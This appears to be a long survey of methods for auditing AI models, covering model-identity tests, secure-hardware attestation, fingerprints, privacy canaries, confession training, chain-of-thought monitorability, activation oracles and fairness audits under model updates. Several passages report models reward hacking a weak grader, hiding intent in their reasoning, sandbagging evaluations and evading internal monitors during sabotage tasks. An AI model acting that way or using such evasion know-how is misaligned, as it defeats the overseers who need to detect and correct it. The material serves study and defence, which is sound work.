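### Testing which model a service runs

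If a service doesn't share its random seed, or doesn't know that someone is auditing it, the auditor can compare many of its replies with replies from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests from 2025. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, collects replies to the same prompts from both sources and checks whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. It needs no access to either model's internal scores.

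The other test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one reply from the service and about 100 from the trusted copy for each prompt. The trusted copy scores each reply by how highly it ranks the reply's tokens. If the service runs the same model, its reply's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the service's replies should score in the lowest tenth. If 30 do, the service is almost certainly running something else.

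Both tests check whether the replies are typical of the right model, so many different replies would pass. Token-DiFR leaves the provider far less freedom because the shared seed determines nearly every token. But auditors can already test some open models without a shared seed by asking the service to use no randomness. The trusted copy should then give almost the same reply. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

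A mismatch is often an honest mistake. When Moonshot AI compared companies that serve its model Kimi K2, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to the original in how they used software tools. Anthropic disclosed that for weeks a bug had kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, which led to errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. An audit that caught these faults earlier would have improved the service.

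A provider may also use the wrong model for only some customers. If a cheaper model generates 10% of replies, an auditor needs 22 randomly chosen replies for a 90% chance of including at least one from that model. Each reply must be long enough to test on its own. The auditor should choose from replies already sent to real users, because the provider may recognise test prompts.

### Using secure hardware

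A trusted execution environment can show which program produced an answer without anyone running it again. The process is called attestation:

1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program and model in its protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint, together with a fresh random number from the auditor, using a secret key that belongs to the chip.
3. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the audited model.

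The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old signature. The weights can stay secret, since the auditor sees only their fingerprint.

Running everything this way can be very slow. Jin and colleagues trained a small image model inside the protected area of a recent Intel server processor. It took 210.7 seconds, about 31 times as long as the 6.8 seconds for ordinary training on a graphics processor. Most of the difference probably comes from using a slower kind of chip, because they estimate that protection makes the same work on an ordinary processor only 1.5 to 2 times slower. Memory was also limited to 16 GB, which the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model would fill at two bytes each. Some graphics processors now have protected areas too, but Jin and colleagues consider support for them inconsistent, and the Intel result doesn't show how fast they would be.

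AFTune avoids most of this slowdown by using secure hardware only for the checks. Training runs at nearly full speed on ordinary graphics processors, and the secure processor later re-runs the chosen blocks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, re-running one block took 48 seconds at the middle setting. Checking 5% of the 128 blocks would take about six minutes, and checking all of them would take 1.7 hours, though the training run itself lasted 76 seconds. Several secure processors can share the checks without slowing the developer's service.

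An auditor who relies on attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who obtained the signing keys could produce valid signatures for a program that never ran, and a design flaw could let the machine's owner read or alter what the chip is meant to protect. Su and colleagues cite recent research that found such risks in AI systems on secure hardware. The manufacturer may also sell chips to the developer or compete with it, so a regulator should ask who controls the keys and how quickly the manufacturer withdraws compromised ones.

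Attestation, like a zero-knowledge proof, doesn't by itself stop a lender from deciding most applications with another model. To prevent this, the secure server can sign each decision together with its application. An applicant or a regulator can then reject any decision without a valid signature.

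## Building auditability into the model

A developer can make a model easier to audit by training something extra into it, such as secret answers that identify it or a second output that reports its mistakes. This can give the auditor evidence that ordinary answers don't contain. But the extra training changes the weights the model uses for every answer, so a bad design could make the model worse for all its users.

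### Fingerprints that identify a model

A fingerprint is a secret prompt, called the key, paired with an unusual answer that the developer trains the model to give. If a company claims to have built its own model, but that model gives the right answers to 20 keys, the company almost certainly copied the fingerprinted model. The test needs only black-box access, and the auditor doesn't have to run a trusted copy for comparison.

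Choosing the keys is difficult. A model can learn answers to random strings of tokens with hardly any effect on its normal performance, but a dishonest company can easily recognise and block these strings. Keys that look like normal questions are hard to block, but pairing them with random answers damages the model because it has to learn that a very unlikely word follows an ordinary sentence.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, solve this with answers that are uncommon but still sensible. Suppose the key ends with "For the beach, remember to pack", and the model gives these probabilities for the next word (the numbers are invented):

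| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| sunscreen | 50% |
| a | 20% |
| your | 15% |
| water | 5% |
| towels | 4% |
| books | 3% |
| all others | 3% |

The method sets aside the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, which here removes the first three. It then picks one of the next three at random, for example "towels", and the developer trains the model to give that answer. After each training step, the developer averages the new weights with the original ones, counting the originals three times as much. A quarter of the training data is text from the original model. Both measures keep the model close to its earlier behaviour.

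Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They claim in the abstract that this caused no loss of performance, but their results show a small loss on a standard set of benchmarks. Earlier schemes either used keys that were easy to block or could add only a few hundred fingerprints before performance dropped significantly. The new fingerprints also survived fine-tuning better than the older designs.

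The evidence is strong even if fine-tuning erases some of the fingerprints. Because the method picks each answer at random from three words, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching it. The chance that such a model matches at least m of M keys is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{3}\right)^2\right)$$

With 20 keys, the bound is about 0.5% for 14 matches and about 2 in 100 million for all 20.

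A developer needs many fingerprints because each test may reveal its keys, and the company under test can then block them. At 20 keys per test, 24,576 fingerprints are enough for 1,228 tests. A developer who supplies several companies can also put different fingerprints in each copy, so a match shows which company's copy is in use.

Another method, from *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), trains the model to leave a statistical pattern in its replies on a chosen subject. Across three models and eight benchmarks, accuracy dropped significantly only on a programming test for the smallest model, which had about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning affects small models more strongly, so they can probably take less marking before their accuracy drops.

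Fingerprints are better evidence of who made a model than of whether it has changed. A lender could pass an audit and then retrain its model to be less fair, and the model could still answer every key correctly, because good fingerprints survive retraining. To check whether the lender still runs the audited version, an auditor needs a test that fails after any change, such as comparing the weights with a commitment.

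### Marked data

The owner of a dataset can use a similar method to find out whether a developer trained on it. The owner adds a few examples that pair a rare phrase with an arbitrary answer, then checks whether later models respond to the phrase with that answer. Nasery and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that uses backdoors to verify whether someone fine-tuned a model on a specific dataset.

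If the owner picks each answer at random from ten possibilities and records the choices in advance, a model that never saw the data has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching five out of five. A failure to match is much weaker evidence, because the developer may have removed the odd examples or trained on them too briefly for the model to learn them.

The marks do not affect a developer who never uses the data, but a developer who does use it, perhaps with permission, gets a model that has learned some arbitrary answers. The results for fingerprints do not show that this is harmless, because the owner of the data cannot apply the weight averaging that protects a fingerprinted model. The owner should therefore use no more marks than the test needs.

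### Canaries for privacy audits

A model can retain details about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M meets the limit if

$$P[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

for any two datasets D and D' that differ by one record, and any set O of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet the limit by adding noise during training and proving mathematically that the noise is sufficient. A programming mistake can invalidate the proof, so an auditor may want to test the actual procedure.

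The traditional test trains the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without a canary, an artificial example designed to be easy to detect. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in a single run instead:

1. The auditor prepares the canaries and flips a fair coin for each one. The developer adds those that come up heads to the training data.
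2. The developer trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, such as how much training reduced the model's error on it.
4. The auditor guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest scores were not, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. The auditor compares the number of correct guesses with the number that the claimed ε allows.

If δ is negligible, the chance of a correct guess is at most

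$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

For a claimed ε of 1, this is 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. An auditor who makes 100 guesses should therefore get about 73 right at most, apart from luck. Steinke and colleagues give a simple formula for how much luck to allow. With r guesses and a false-alarm rate of β, the auditor rejects the claim if the number of correct guesses exceeds

$$\frac{r\,e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,r\ln(1/\beta)}$$

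For 100 guesses and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 73.1 + 12.2 = 85.3, so 90 correct guesses are enough to reject the claim. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation lowers the threshold to 81. If the claim were true, the chance of 90 or more correct guesses would be about 1 in 37,000. With 90 correct guesses, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least about 1.6.

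A low number of correct guesses does not prove that the claim is true, since a better auditor might have made more. To measure how much their test misses, Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 5,000 canaries. They then compared the audit's lower bound on ε with the ε that the mathematics guaranteed.

| Guaranteed ε | Lower bound from the audit |
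|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

If a developer claims an ε of 1 but a mistake raises it to 2, an audit result of 1.2, like the one in the table, exposes the mistake because it is above the claimed value. If the developer claims 2 and the true value is 4, the audit finds only 1.8, which is below the claimed value, so the developer passes.

At an ε of 8, the audited model was 76% accurate, compared with 78% for a model without the audit. This two-point loss is in addition to any loss from the privacy noise. A lender would have to decide whether better evidence of privacy is worth rejecting more good applicants.

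The lower bounds in the table also come from the most favourable setting, in which the auditor sees every intermediate version of the model and can insert artificial updates directly into training. Steinke and colleagues tried different numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which makes the true confidence somewhat lower than the stated 95%. An auditor can avoid this by using separate data to choose the number of guesses.

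With black-box access, adding more canaries does not always improve an audit. Too few give too little evidence, but a model may be unable to memorise many, which makes each one harder to detect. Adding ordinary training data weakens the test further. *UniAud* (2025) also warns that one-run audits with black-box access can understate the privacy risk. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) identifies conditions under which a one-run audit cannot work.

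Canaries can also interfere with each other. If two canaries are nearly identical and only one is in the training data, the model will do well on both, so the auditor is likely to guess wrongly that both were included. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) start with examples that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect those of the other canaries. They then adjust the examples so that the model represents them in unrelated directions.

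On three image datasets, this method found more leakage than earlier canary designs for one-run audits. It also reduced the computing needed to design the canaries by up to a factor of 100, which matters because a design that needs a lot of computing can cancel out the reduction from training only once. Stronger canaries might also let an auditor use fewer of them, which would reduce the loss of accuracy.

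### Training a model to report its own failures

A developer can train a model to write a separate report after each answer, stating whether the answer followed the model's instructions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of this method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In the report, called a confession, the model lists the instructions that applied, assesses whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties.

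In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. Its confession reported that the letter did not meet the sentence-length requirement.

OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately during training. Suppose an answer that secretly breaks a rule earns 8 points because it looks good, and an honest confession earns 5. If the developer deducted 10 points for admitting the violation, the model would score higher by hiding it. With separate rewards, the model keeps the 8 points for its answer whatever it confesses, and it earns the most for the confession by being honest. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's researchers comparing this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

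Separate rewards are also meant to leave the main answer unaffected, because the confession can't change the answer's reward. But the same weights produce both outputs, so training that improves the confession can still change the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that this could in theory reduce task performance. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, which is the right comparison, but its announcement doesn't include task scores for either model. The announcement therefore provides evidence that confessions are often honest, but it doesn't show whether training the model to confess affects its performance.

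Another of OpenAI's experiments used a weak grader that the model could fool. As training went on, the model's answers scored higher with this grader but lower with a stronger one. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, even though the same weak grader scored them. Confessions can thus help an auditor notice that training has gone wrong, but they do not prevent the problem.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. An auditor should therefore ask what share of violations went unreported. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to ambiguous instructions or to the model not recognising its mistake.

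Such mistakes can matter as much to users as deliberate ones. Confessions also cannot reveal a pattern across many answers, such as the loan model's 13-point approval gap.

*Split Personality Training* puts the reporting behaviour in an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights. The developer switches the adapter off while the model answers and on when the auditor wants a report. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the answer, which is a stronger guarantee than separate rewards. The auditor must still confirm that the developer switches the adapter off for answers in the live service. Both methods use extra computing to write the report, but an auditor who only needs a sample can reduce this by requesting reports on one answer in 100.

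### What readable reasoning costs

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor or an automated monitor can read this text to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Keeping the text readable and informative may require a developer to give up some accuracy or efficiency.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to make solutions easier to check. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They trained a larger model to write both correct solutions that the verifier accepted and wrong ones that fooled it. During training, the correct solutions became easier for people to check under time pressure, and the wrong ones became harder to detect.

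The accuracy of the model that wrote honest solutions also rose during training, but a model trained only to give correct answers might have improved more. The effect of training for legibility on accuracy is the difference between the two models' accuracy at the end of training.

More recent work uses the term "monitorability tax" in two senses. In *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, the tax is the gain a developer forgoes by not rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor approves of. Such rewards can make the model both more capable and better behaved at first. With too much of this training, however, the model keeps cheating on its tasks but no longer reveals its intention in the reasoning, so a developer who wants honest reasoning may have to avoid such training.

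OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the term for what developers give up by choosing a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. In some of them, the tester adds a hint to a problem and checks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

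OpenAI then trained a series of models whose initial training differed in computing by a factor of more than 100. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 25 billion needs 6,000. The computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model needs about 1.5 times as much in total. (These numbers are invented.)

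A developer could instead use the extra computing to let the large model reason for longer. The large model would be slightly more capable but harder to monitor, and OpenAI calls that difference in capability the "tax". It gives no single figure because the tax varies with model size and reasoning length. OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability only on mathematics, science and coding, and did not measure how long users would wait.

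Asking the model a follow-up question adds less overhead, because the auditor can do it only for suspicious answers. OpenAI found that asking questions such as whether the model had used a hint made monitoring more effective. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning behind the follow-up answer, so an auditor who sees only answers gains much less.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

These methods become less useful if the reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage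 tasks.

OpenAI stressed that the findings about evasion came largely from tests that told the model to evade. It also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning. But monitorability also fell in the standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card describes significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Shorter reasoning alone therefore does not explain the decline.

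The model's architecture may have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient design called recurrent depth, in which the model passes its work through some of the same layers repeatedly. Part of the reasoning then produces no text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the coverage had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the design. A developer who limits such a design to keep the reasoning readable gives up some efficiency.

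Astra's decline may have other causes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that models that reason outside language limit what a monitor can see. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes some losses of monitorability to badly specified rewards and lists other possible causes, including developers accidentally letting a model's reasoning affect its grades. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require training versions of Astra that differ in only one respect, which is very expensive for a model of that size.

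Reading the reasoning also makes the service more expensive to run. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". This monitoring doesn't change the model's answers.

A regulator could ask developers to measure monitorability at each release. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions for effective monitoring and, for each, an indicator that developers could publish. One condition is that reading the model's reasoning must catch more than watching its actions alone. OpenAI has released data and code from its own evaluations, which should make it easier to compare developers. For an audit of performance, the disclosure should also include task scores and computing costs, so readers can see what the developer gave up to keep the reasoning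 readable.

### Reading activations and leaving the weights alone

An auditor with access to a model's internal activations can train a separate tool to read them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes one such tool, a copy of a language model fitted with an adapter, which takes another model's activations as input and answers plain-language questions about them. The audited model's weights and answers stay the same, so the method cannot reduce its accuracy.

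The extra computing is modest. Training an oracle took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on one H200 for a model with 70 billion. Training used about a million examples. An auditor can use the oracle on fine-tuned versions of the same model without retraining the oracle, so one oracle could serve many companies that adapt the same open model.

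Researchers test such tools on models they have deliberately given a known property. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to study whether a system can recognise a test without mentioning it. The researchers feed activations from three depths of the model to the oracle and ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

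An oracle's accuracy on such models can be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. For example, if a prompt contains the words "this is a test", an oracle could answer correctly without detecting anything about what the model believes. An auditor should therefore give the same questions to a language model that sees only the text. If the oracle is right in 90% of cases and the text-only model in 88%, reading the activations adds only two percentage points.

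*Building Better Activation Oracles* also reports that current oracles hallucinate, give vague answers and offer no way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. It proposes better training data and activations from more layers and positions as partial remedies. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes another weakness, which is that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. It compares oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from the original model or a version fine-tuned for Taboo, a game in which the model must not reveal a secret word. An auditor should therefore be wary of an oracle that the developer trained on the audited model, and should test it on the concept in question.

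Even a fairly accurate oracle produces many false alarms when the property it detects is rare. Suppose an oracle detects a hidden objective in 90% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 10% of those that don't. If 5% of models have a hidden objective, the oracle would correctly flag 45 of every 1,000 models and wrongly flag 95, so about a third of its reports would be right. An auditor can use an oracle to decide which models to examine more closely, but needs other evidence before failing a model.

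## Keeping an audit valid when the model is updated

An audit describes one version of a model, and the developer may replace that version before the auditor finishes. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points out that a comprehensive audit can take several months because engineers, lawyers and compliance staff all have to contribute. For example, GPT-6 Astra will be more than four months old when Transluce finishes its assessment at OpenAI in about mid-January.

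A developer could freeze the model until the next audit, but this usually reduces performance. Suppose the lender passed its audit with Birch, which was 88% accurate and had a gap of eight points. A year later the economy has changed, Birch is right about only 85% of current applicants, and a retrained model would reach 89%. The lender would gain four points of accuracy by switching to the retrained model, but nobody has checked that model's gap.

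Freezing the model doesn't fully protect the finding either, because the gap also depends on who applies. If incomes in group B fall, Birch will reject more applicants from that group, and the gap may exceed the ten-point limit without any update.

### Keeping the answers on the audit set

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, proposed a compromise. The developer may update the model if the new version gives the same answer as the old one on every case in the audit set. It must also stay within a type of model that the auditor knows, such as linear models. The auditor chooses the cases so that no model meeting both conditions can have a very different gap:

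$$|\mu(h')-\hat{\mu}|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } h' \text{ that agrees with } h \text{ on } S$$

Here h is the audited model, h′ the updated one, S the audit set, μ(h′) the new gap, μ̂ the auditor's estimate and ε the permitted error. Yan and Zhang call such an audit manipulation-proof because it also holds if a developer switches models on purpose. The auditor can check the condition at any time by sending the model the audit set again.

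This guarantee can require far more queries than an ordinary estimate. Suppose group A has 10,000 members, the lender rejects everyone in group B, and its model could accept any subset of group A. An auditor who queries 24 random members of group A can estimate the gap in acceptance rates to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. To ensure that the gap stays within 25 points of the estimate after an update, the auditor has to query at least 5,000 members.

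Yan and Zhang's practical method looks for a smaller set:

1. The auditor fits a stand-in model to the answers received so far.
2. The auditor searches for two models that match the stand-in on the planned questions but have very different gaps, and adds questions that rule out such pairs.
3. When no such pair remains, the auditor sends the questions to the lender's model.
4. If every answer matches the stand-in's, the audit is finished. If not, the auditor refits the stand-in and starts again.

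### Why this can fix the whole model

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, and the auditor knows this. The auditor repeatedly halves the range from $0 to $128,000 and learns in seven queries that the model rejects an income of $39,000 and approves one of $40,000. Any model of this type that keeps both answers must have its cut-off between those two incomes. This keeps the gap nearly fixed, but it also prevents the lender from raising the cut-off to $45,000 if a recession makes that a better choice.

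Flexible models cause the same problem. In the earlier example based on *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, the auditor had to query 97% of applicants to guarantee the gap to within three points, so the lender could then change its decisions on no more than 3% of applicants.

Ajarra and Basu conclude that the condition rules out meaningful updates. This is true for both examples, but not for every type of model. Yan and Zhang's method can stop as soon as all the remaining models have similar gaps, even if they disagree about individual applicants.

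A smaller audit set gives the developer more freedom and the public less protection. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap can still grow after an audit of B cases if the model can fit anything. The increase is at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

where s_max is the size of the larger group and N is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the developer reversed them. Among the 1,000 applications in the earlier example, the lender could widen the gap by approving the 210 people it rejected in group A and rejecting the 208 it approved in group B, so N is 418. After 100 queries, the gap can still grow by at least 318/600, or 53 points. The formula is exact only for groups of equal size, and a direct calculation gives 62 points. Even this figure assumes that the auditor somehow knew which 100 decisions to protect.

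In tests with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than the formula gives. They also found that choosing cases close to the model's dividing line between approval and rejection worked better than choosing at random, especially for neural networks.

### Allowing a few answers to change

Even routine retraining may break Yan and Zhang's condition that the model keep all its audit answers. If a retrained model decides 2% of applicants differently, it has less than a 2% chance of keeping all its answers on 200 random audit cases. In *Change-Relaxed Active Fairness Auditing* (2023), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore proposed allowing a few answers to change. With five changes allowed, the same model would pass about 79% of the time.

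Experiments on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants tested tolerances of two and five changes by counting the queries needed to narrow the range of possible gaps to 25 points. For decision trees, the relaxed method saved up to 400 queries, or about two-thirds. For linear models, a tolerance of two changes took about 50 more queries than the other methods, and after 200 queries all the methods did equally well.

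Godinot and colleagues also found that Yan and Zhang's original method was never much better than random sampling. Yan and Zhang had reported that it gave the strongest guarantee for a fixed number of queries. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2023 study judged every method with five changes allowed, and the original method was not designed to allow any. The 2023 study is preliminary, and a 25-point range is too wide to enforce a ten-point limit, but the study suggests that auditors should try a random sample before a complicated search.

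### Declaring the next models in advance

Ajarra and Basu drop the requirement to keep individual answers. The developer tells the auditor which class of models it may switch to, and the auditor looks for models in that class with the same gap as the audited model. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model the developer uses now.

Suppose the lender uses Birch, whose gap is eight points, and declares four possible successors. The auditor treats the gap as unchanged if it moves by half a point or less. The figures are invented.

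| Candidate | Accuracy | Gap | Keeps the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 91% | 8.3 points | Yes |
| Fir | 92% | 12 points | No |
| Hazel | 89% | 7.8 points | Yes |
| Larch | 90% | 3 points | No |

A class is weakly auditable if an auditor can use a limited number of cases to reliably find one model whose gap is as close to the old one as the class allows. Here, the auditor could return only Hazel. A class is strongly auditable if the auditor can reliably find every model that keeps the gap, and only those, which here means returning both Elm and Hazel. A lender told only about Hazel gives up the two extra points of accuracy that Elm offers.

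The example also shows a flaw in trying to preserve a property exactly. Larch is more accurate than Hazel and treats the groups more equally, but the auditor has to exclude it because its gap has changed. Ajarra and Basu also measure the gap without its sign, so a model that favours group B by eight points would count as equivalent to one that favours group A by eight. A regulator should ask for every model whose gap is within the legal limit in either direction.

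### Which classes an auditor can handle

Any finite list of models is both weakly and strongly auditable, and the number of cases needed grows slowly with the length of the list. For a precision of five points and 95% confidence, Ajarra and Basu's formula for weak auditing gives about 47,000 cases for four candidates and 86,000 for a thousand. These figures are cautious because the guarantee is general, and the formula leaves out a constant. With ordinary survey statistics, the auditor could measure the gaps of Birch and all four candidates to within five points using fewer than 3,000 applications.

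An infinite class, such as all linear models, needs a different measure of size. The usual one is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, which treats combinations as the same if they discriminate in the same way. SP stands for statistical parity, another term for demographic parity.

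Two applicants from group A and one from group B can be approved or rejected in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps. For example, approving everyone and rejecting everyone both give a gap of zero, and if only one applicant from group A is approved, it doesn't matter which. Counting five patterns instead of eight lowers the dimension from 3 to about 2.3. (Under the definition as printed, there would still be eight patterns, so the example is a better guide to what Ajarra and Basu mean.) The number of cases an auditor needs is roughly proportional to this dimension, and it quadruples when the permitted error halves.

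| Declared class | Weakly auditable | Strongly auditable |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list of models | Yes | Yes |
| An infinite class with a finite SP dimension, such as linear models with ten inputs | Yes | No general guarantee |
| A class with an infinite VC dimension, such as neural networks of unlimited size | No | No |

For the middle row, Ajarra and Basu suggest randomly sampling models from the class and estimating the share that keep the gap. A neural network of fixed size also belongs in this row, but its dimension may be so large that the audit needs an impractical number of cases.

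### How well the method worked

Ajarra and Basu audited a logistic regression and considered two updates, one to a small neural network and one to a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They used the COMPAS data and a set of student records, and drew a finite sample of models from each new class. These are the results with 1,000 labelled cases:

| Data | New type of model | Error in the gap | Error in the share of models that keep the gap | Running time |
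|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Neural network | 2.33 points | 0.25 points | 1.9 ms |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 2.33 points | 0.5 points | 1.3 ms |
| Students | Neural network | 0.82 points | 0 | 1.7 ms |
| Students | Random forest | 0.82 points | Practically 0 | 1.2 ms |

According to the paper's text, the error in the gap stayed below the 0.5-point tolerance, but all four results in its table are above it. An error of 2.33 points could still be acceptable for a lender well within a ten-point limit. The main results omit the new models' accuracy, so they don't show how much a developer gains from being free to switch.

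### What a declared class leaves open

A developer often cannot describe its next model, because the design depends on data it hasn't collected and on which experiments succeed. As a precaution, it could declare a broad class of models, but the auditor would then need more cases. A narrow class is easier to audit but may leave out the model the developer eventually wants. The declaration also reveals product plans, and the auditor still has to confirm that the deployed model is one of those approved.

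Preserving one property of a model does not preserve the others. Elm has almost the same gap as Birch, but it might wrongly reject far more applicants under 25, or be easier to trick with a false statement of income. Ajarra and Basu show that their framework can also handle prediction error and robustness to altered inputs, but the auditor has to choose those properties beforehand. Each extra condition also leaves fewer permitted models, so the lender is less likely to find an accurate one.

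When a property is as easy to measure as the approval gap, it is usually simpler to test each new model when it is ready. A declared class is more useful when the developer has to switch models too quickly to wait for a new test, for example when a market crash makes the current model unreliable.

### Testing again on a schedule

Measuring the gap to within three points takes at most 4,270 queries. Repeating this test every quarter would add about 2.3% to the yearly load of a lender that receives 2,000 applications a day. Running it daily on the live system would triple the load.

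Full audits are much more expensive to repeat. Brundage and colleagues estimate that four audits a year at their lowest level of assurance would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million.

New York City's Local Law 144, the EU's Digital Services Act and Illinois SB 315 all require yearly audits. A yearly audit doesn't restrict updates, but if a developer releases a new version every month and the auditor tests only one of them, the other eleven go untested.

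### Watching for changes between audits

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by repeating a few queries. Companies that sell access to language models usually offer versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but their behaviour can still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 involving changes to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X. Two involved employees acting without permission, according to Grok's developer, and the third was a faulty update.

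In one method for detecting changes, the auditor sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the auditor averages them over ten replies from each period and checks whether the averages differ more than chance would explain.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They compared it with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 algebra questions. The score below is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The prices are for one sample an hour at GPT-4.1's rates.

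| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

At one sample an hour, collecting ten new replies takes about ten hours. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble with LoRA add-ons. Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Six of the ten providers averaged between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per service a year.

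Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that needs only the model's reply to detect changes. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's top choice, so even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

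The auditor sends random prompts three times each, with randomness set to its minimum, and keeps those that get more than one answer. Finding these prompts takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. Suppose a prompt used to get "red" and "blue" equally often. If the next ten replies are all the same, the model has probably changed, because an unchanged model would give ten identical replies only about 0.2% of the time. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that rely only on replies, and its developers tried it on 131 services.

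An auditor with a trusted copy of the audited model can instead use the ranking test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The test avoids recognisable query patterns, so a provider can't easily send the auditor's questions to a different model. For classifiers such as the loan model, simple methods are worth trying first, because Godinot found that most published methods of fingerprinting a model did no better than a simple baseline.

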